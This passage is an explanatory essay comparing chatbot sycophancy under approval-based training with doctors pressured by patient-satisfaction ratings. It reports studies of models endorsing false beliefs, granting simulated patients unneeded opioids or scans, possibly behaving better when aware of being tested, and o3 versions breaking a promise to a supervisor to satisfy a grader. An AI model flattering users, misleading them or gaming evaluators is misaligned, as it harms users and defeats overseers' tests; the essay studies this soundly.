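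The experiment shows that approval feedback alone can produce such behavior. It can't show how often this happens in commercial products. The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, used models that were small by commercial standards, and trained them on the users' approval without the other reward signals that a company like OpenAI would combine with it.

### Other causes of sycophancy

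Some sycophancy begins before RLHF. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, asked models for their opinions after a user had described his or her views. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would prefer, and this was about as true of models without RLHF as of models with it. One possible reason is that people in the training text often talk with others who share their views, so a model that predicts text well will predict agreement.

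The finding did not hold for every model. In 2023 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist ran the same kind of test on OpenAI models that had not yet had any such training and found little or no sycophancy at any size. Sharma's team found that their model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that pushing it toward higher reward increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. One would expect this from the covariance result, since the effect depends on both the starting model and the scores.

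Developers can also make a model more sycophantic without training it on anyone's approval. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models on conversations that they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The warmer models made more factual errors and were about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Training models in the same way to sound colder did not have this effect, so the cause was the warmth rather than the extra training. Approval may still play an indirect part, since companies make chatbots warm largely because they believe users like it.

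How much sycophancy researchers find also depends on what they count. Shapira and colleagues counted only agreement with false beliefs, while Cheng's team counted endorsements of the user's conduct. In 2025, Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues found that undue agreement and undue praise correspond to different patterns of activity inside a model, and that they could increase or decrease one with little effect on the other. Researchers who combine the two into a single score can therefore miss a change in either.

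Even agreement with false beliefs is hard to measure. A model that drops a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" may have learned to yield to users, or it may have had low confidence in the answer. To tell which, researchers need to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and measure how much the answer changes. Personal disputes posted on forums have no correct answer, so the only standard is the verdict of other readers, who may be harsher than a good friend would be.

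These problems make it uncertain how much sycophancy RLHF causes in total. They matter less for the narrower claim that approval feedback can increase sycophancy, because the evidence for that claim compares the same model before and after optimization.

### Sycophancy in the models of late 2026

Developers now measure sycophancy before releasing a model, and by their own tests it is falling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published in September, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each, an AI investigator tries to draw bad behavior out of the model and an AI judge scores the result. The audit defines sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than its earlier models. It had earlier reported a marked improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

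However, both models had a slightly worse manner than their predecessors. Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely to discourage or moralize. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on the same measure and was also less warm. This is consistent with the link between warmth and sycophancy that Ibrahim's team found, although Anthropic also changed many other things between these models.

Mythos 5.1 also complies more often than recent Claude models did when a company that builds on it tells it to assert something false that seems fairly harmless. Anthropic classifies this as dishonesty under pressure rather than sycophancy, but the user is misled either way.

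OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for a related problem, which uses long simulated conversations to check how a model handles users who may come to depend on it emotionally. Astra broke OpenAI's rules less often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, so its scores don't show how often ordinary users meet the problem. Scores from Anthropic's audit have the same limitation and are useful mainly for comparing one model with another.

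The models may also behave better in an audit than they do with users. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) highlighted a figure from the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, signs inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it made the model more careful, the audit would understate how often the model flatters people in ordinary use.

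## Where the hospital case matches the chatbot case and where it does not

Emergency doctors complained most about patients who came for a particular drug and would give a bad rating to any doctor who refused. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) put chatbots in the same position. They had 19 models play the doctor in 1,425 simulated consultations, while another model played a patient demanding care that medical guidelines advise against. The patients asked for opioids for back pain from lifting, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a migraine, and they kept pressing for ten exchanges whatever the doctor replied.

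Each model's instructions included the relevant guideline. They also stated that "patient satisfaction and anxiety reduction are important" but that the model had to balance them against sound medical advice. The table shows how often the models agreed to the request.

| Model | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 models | 27.2% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
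| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56% | 32% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each model's figure comes from only 25 consultations, but chance can't explain a range from 0% to 100%. The patient's tactics made little difference, since pleading fear, citing a study and simply insisting each worked between 35% and 39% of the time.

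The experiment can't show whether training on approval made the models give in. Peng and colleagues suspect it contributed, but they didn't compare any model with a version that lacked such training, and the models differ in many other ways. They ran the test in October 2025, so every model in it is now old.

Newer models did better than most in a related test. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with simulated patients who insisted on a wrong diagnosis. When that diagnosis was plausible, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, compared with an average of 32.1% for all nine. But Luna dropped its original diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, more often for a third diagnosis than for the patient's. The test also didn't cover requests for treatment, and a model that resists a wrong diagnosis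 may still give in to those.

In the emergency simulation, the models gave in least often on opioids. The Yelp study found a similar pattern among doctors, who ordered slightly more tests and scans after their first public rating but didn't detectably spend more on opioids. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) also cites a study in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain. Peng and colleagues suggest that the models' training text is full of warnings about opioids, while the harm from an unneeded scan is delayed and hard to see.

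That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each request in the simulation came with a different illness, so the models may have been reacting to the illness (a headache, for example) rather than the request (a scan). The Yelp study measured spending, which can miss prescriptions for cheap opioids. Two studies with such different methods could easily agree by coincidence. If the pattern is real, though, opioid prescribing is a poor test of the effects of approval, because approval would do more damage through requests that seem harmless.

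### A survey score and a training score

A hospital doctor who refused a patient opioids in 2013 had almost nothing to fear from Medicare. The patient might never receive a survey, and one bad reply would hardly change the hospital's score or the payments based on it a year or more later. During RLHF, by contrast, every answer the chatbot gives gets a score that directly shapes its later answers, without anyone having to care about money or remember which answer earned the score.

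Doctors don't follow the formula for RLHF, but it gives a sense of how much the strength of the pressure matters. In the earlier example, a pressure of β = 4 raised the agreement rate from 30% to 76%, but a pressure of 0.1 would raise it only to 31%. The comparison of 47 Michigan hospitals could not have detected a change that small, so we can infer little about the effect of a strong reward from the weak evidence against Medicare's payments. Surveys that employers used to judge individual doctors are a closer match for RLHF, and the doctors' complaint is better supported in those cases.

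In some ways, though, the doctors were under more pressure. A doctor with a bonus at stake has a reason to please each new patient, but pleasing a user brings a chatbot no reward unless its developer later trains on that conversation. Developers also usually train on other signals besides approval.

Doctors were short of time as well. Fenton and colleagues point out that doctors can keep patients satisfied without granting their requests by addressing their concerns, but that this takes longer visits. In 2019 Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett reported that primary care doctors were about a third more likely to prescribe opioids for new pain late in the workday than at its start. A chatbot can write a careful explanation in seconds at any hour, so it has no need to grant a request to save time or effort, but it will still learn to do so if raters prefer that.

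### Beliefs about the reward

Doctors acted on what they believed the ratings rewarded, and some were mistaken. Medicare could hope to relieve the pressure to prescribe opioids just by announcing that the pain questions no longer counted.

Training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, regardless of what anyone believes, including habits that the developer neither wanted nor knew about. OpenAI did not want GPT-4o to flatter people, but the April 2025 update made it do so.

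However, some models have started to behave more like the doctors. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The researchers then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents stating that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others on documents stating the reverse.

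The researchers then gave the copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told the grader rewards finishing | Told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies weren't just imitating an example. The late version sided with whatever it believed the grader wanted, even against the company's leadership. A model like this could misjudge its incentives, as the doctors did, and flatter people because it wrongly believed that raters liked flattery.

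The experiment didn't test that possibility. It used automatic graders and programming tasks rather than human approval and conversation, and it followed a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also expect the tendency to vary with the setting, so a model could think about graders when it writes code but not when it gives advice. Still, the result weakens the contrast between doctors who respond to beliefs and models that respond only to scores.

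### Licenses, lawsuits and norms

A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose a license, face a malpractice suit or go to prison. A chatbot faces none of these penalties, so any restraint has to come from its training and instructions. A doctor would risk a career by cheering on patients who said they had stopped taking their medication. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reported that ChatGPT seemed to do this after the April update, with replies such as "I am so proud of you."

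In *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Allen Frances and two other psychiatrists argue that the basic difference between medicine and chatbots is that health professionals follow a duty to do no harm, while companies design chatbots to keep people engaged. They accept that doctors have often harmed patients, but blame this almost entirely on "ignorance, superstition, and excessive therapeutic zeal" rather than money.

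The opioid epidemic fits that account badly. Drug company marketing drove much of it, and doctors had licenses and oaths throughout. The norms also changed. In 1998 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, issued model guidelines meant to reassure doctors that they would not be disciplined for prescribing opioids properly for pain. Enforcement was weak too. *Breaking Bad Opioid Sorting* (Ng, Sagl and Xiang, 2026) notes that the Drug Enforcement Administration can revoke a doctor's permission to prescribe opioids but rarely does.

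The psychiatrists also overgeneralize when they call screen time the most fundamental goal of all chatbot programming. OpenAI's account of its own training describes several conflicting goals. The emergency simulation also shows that training can produce a firm refusal, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down all 75 patients even though it had no medical license to protect.

Still, Mistral Medium 3.1 had the same guidelines in its instructions and gave in to all 75. Doctors share a medical education and a legal system that rule out some of the worst behavior, whereas each AI developer decides how much restraint to train into its models. Bereaved families have sued chatbot companies, which puts some outside pressure on developers, but a lawsuit comes years after the training decision it concerns.

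### Choosing a doctor and choosing a chatbot

Patients can reward a doctor by coming back, even if they never fill in a survey. Ng and colleagues examined insurance claims from 2016 to 2022 for 11,909 New York-area patients with chronic pain and at least one opioid prescription. Because some of these patients changed doctors, the researchers could separate a doctor's readiness to prescribe from the patients' demands.

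Differences in doctors' willingness to prescribe opioids accounted for about 11% of the variation in prescribing that the analysis could explain. Matching between patients who wanted opioids and doctors willing to prescribe them accounted for about 29%. Most of the rest came from differences among the patients, whichever doctor they saw.

The researchers then simulated a crackdown that removed the top tenth of prescribers. Prescribing fell by only 12%, because patients moved to the next most willing doctors. It fell by 22% when the simulation assigned those patients to new doctors at random.

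Ng and colleagues attribute nearly all of the matching to "non-medical preferences", which goes further than their data support. Their measure of preference includes everything about a patient that age, diagnoses and past treatment don't explain. Insurance claims don't record how much pain a person is in, so some of these patients may have had worse pain and looked for a doctor who would treat it. The paper is also preliminary, and it leaves out people who never received an opioid.

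Doctors who refuse to prescribe opioids may lose patients to doctors who agree, whether or not anybody measures satisfaction, so Medicare could not remove this pressure by changing a survey. Chatbot developers face the same pressure. In Cheng's experiments, people were more inclined to return to the flattering model, so a company that never trained on thumbs-up ratings could still lose users to one that did.

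Switching is also much easier for chatbot users. A patient has to find a doctor who is taking new patients and accepts their insurance, then wait for an appointment. A user who dislikes one chatbot's answer can paste the question into another within a minute. Going by the emergency simulation, a patient refused by Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have taken the same request to Mistral Medium 3.1, which would always have agreed to it.

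Most people use chatbots from a handful of companies, while opioid prescribing was spread across hundreds of thousands of doctors. If the largest developers all made their models less sycophantic, most users would not come across a more flattering alternative. Those who looked for one would still find it, because anyone can download an openly released model and retrain it to flatter them.

### How much satisfaction is worth

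Rewarding satisfaction does little harm if people are mostly satisfied by good care. Cathal Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (2013) and found that patients who reported better experiences usually also had safer and more effective care, and were more likely to take their medicines and get preventive care. Picker's *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety* summarizes a newer review of 30 studies, which also found mostly positive links with safety, though not in every study. Picker is a charity that runs patient surveys, so it has some stake in the answer.

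Trinh, Fortier and Kain (2019) argue in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* that surgical patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, so they rate what they can see, such as communication and empathy. These qualities are valuable, and patients who understand their instructions are more likely to follow them. But patients could also give high scores to a kind, clear doctor whose medical advice is wrong.

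The most alarming evidence on the other side comes from Fenton and colleagues, who followed 36,428 American adults for an average of almost four years. The most satisfied quarter were 26% more likely to die than the least satisfied quarter, after adjusting for health, income and earlier use of care. In a larger sample, the most satisfied also spent about 9% more on prescription drugs. One explanation is that doctors kept these patients happy by giving them drugs, tests and hospital stays they didn't need.

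Critics replied within months. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) gave several reasons why the methods could have produced a spurious link. Other critics suspected that sick patients, who are more likely to die, are also more satisfied because they depend more on their doctors.

Several of the original researchers then repeated the analysis with 92,952 adults in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for age, income and other background differences. Once they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying within the two-year survey period. Adjusting for chronic diseases and use of care as well barely changed the figure, which counts against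 the critics' point about sickness. But the link appeared only in women.

Unneeded treatment is a poor explanation for that pattern, since it should harm men too. Adjusting for self-reported health may have created part of the link. A cheerful person may rate both her doctor and her health generously. If researchers compare her with a gloomier person who reports the same health, the gloomier person is probably healthier than she is and less likely to die. Neither study recorded whether patients got what they asked for, so neither can show that granting their requests caused any deaths.

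The reviews also can't rule out harm from giving patients what they ask for. Most patients want care that will help them, so satisfaction scores can be higher for good care on average and still reward the wrong decision when a patient asks for something harmful. User approval of chatbots has the same weakness. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested gave higher scores to true answers on most questions, but on the rest they gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user's mistake.

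As Trinh and colleagues point out, nobody can ethically assign patients to a dissatisfied group, so all the evidence on satisfaction and health is observational. But chatbot researchers can run experiments like Cheng's.

### The cost of correction

Some patients suffered when American doctors cut back on opioids. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to avoid raising doses to 90 morphine milligram equivalents a day or more without careful justification. Three years later, "No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing", a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by the people who wrote that advice, criticized others for turning it into hard limits and some doctors for cutting patients off abruptly. The Food and Drug Administration warned the same month that sudden cuts had led to withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

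In 2019 Pooja Lagisetty and colleagues reported on calls to 194 Michigan clinics, in which the caller claimed to be looking for a new doctor for a parent on long-term opioids. About 41% of the clinics said their doctors would not prescribe opioids to the parent. In 2021 Alicia Agnoli and colleagues studied more than 113,000 patients on steady, fairly high doses of opioids. After doctors began reducing the dose, there were 9.3 overdoses and withdrawal crises per 100 patients a year, compared with 5.5 otherwise. Some of the difference may be because doctors chose to reduce doses for patients who were already in trouble.

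These harms followed from cutting prescriptions, not from removing the pain questions. Low prescribing had also become a proxy for good care, and doctors could improve their numbers by abandoning a patient.

Tests for sycophancy can fail in the same way. Every patient in the emergency simulation asked for something unnecessary, so a model that refused every request would never have given in, even if it would refuse morphine to people dying of cancer. To catch this, developers need to include cases where the user is right.

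Chatbot users also protested when a company took away something they liked. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time in a test designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users demanded GPT-4o back, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers, and a week later it made GPT-5 warmer.

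The users who wanted GPT-4o back weren't necessarily asking for flattery. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version in April, and people also missed the model's tone, its writing style and the routines they had built around it. Losing a chatbot is far less dangerous than losing a drug the body depends on, although it may be hard on someone who is isolated or unwell.

ChatGPT's subscribers also had more power than pain patients. They got GPT-4o back within days because they could cancel, whereas patients who lost their prescriptions could rarely get the decision reversed. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, though that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.
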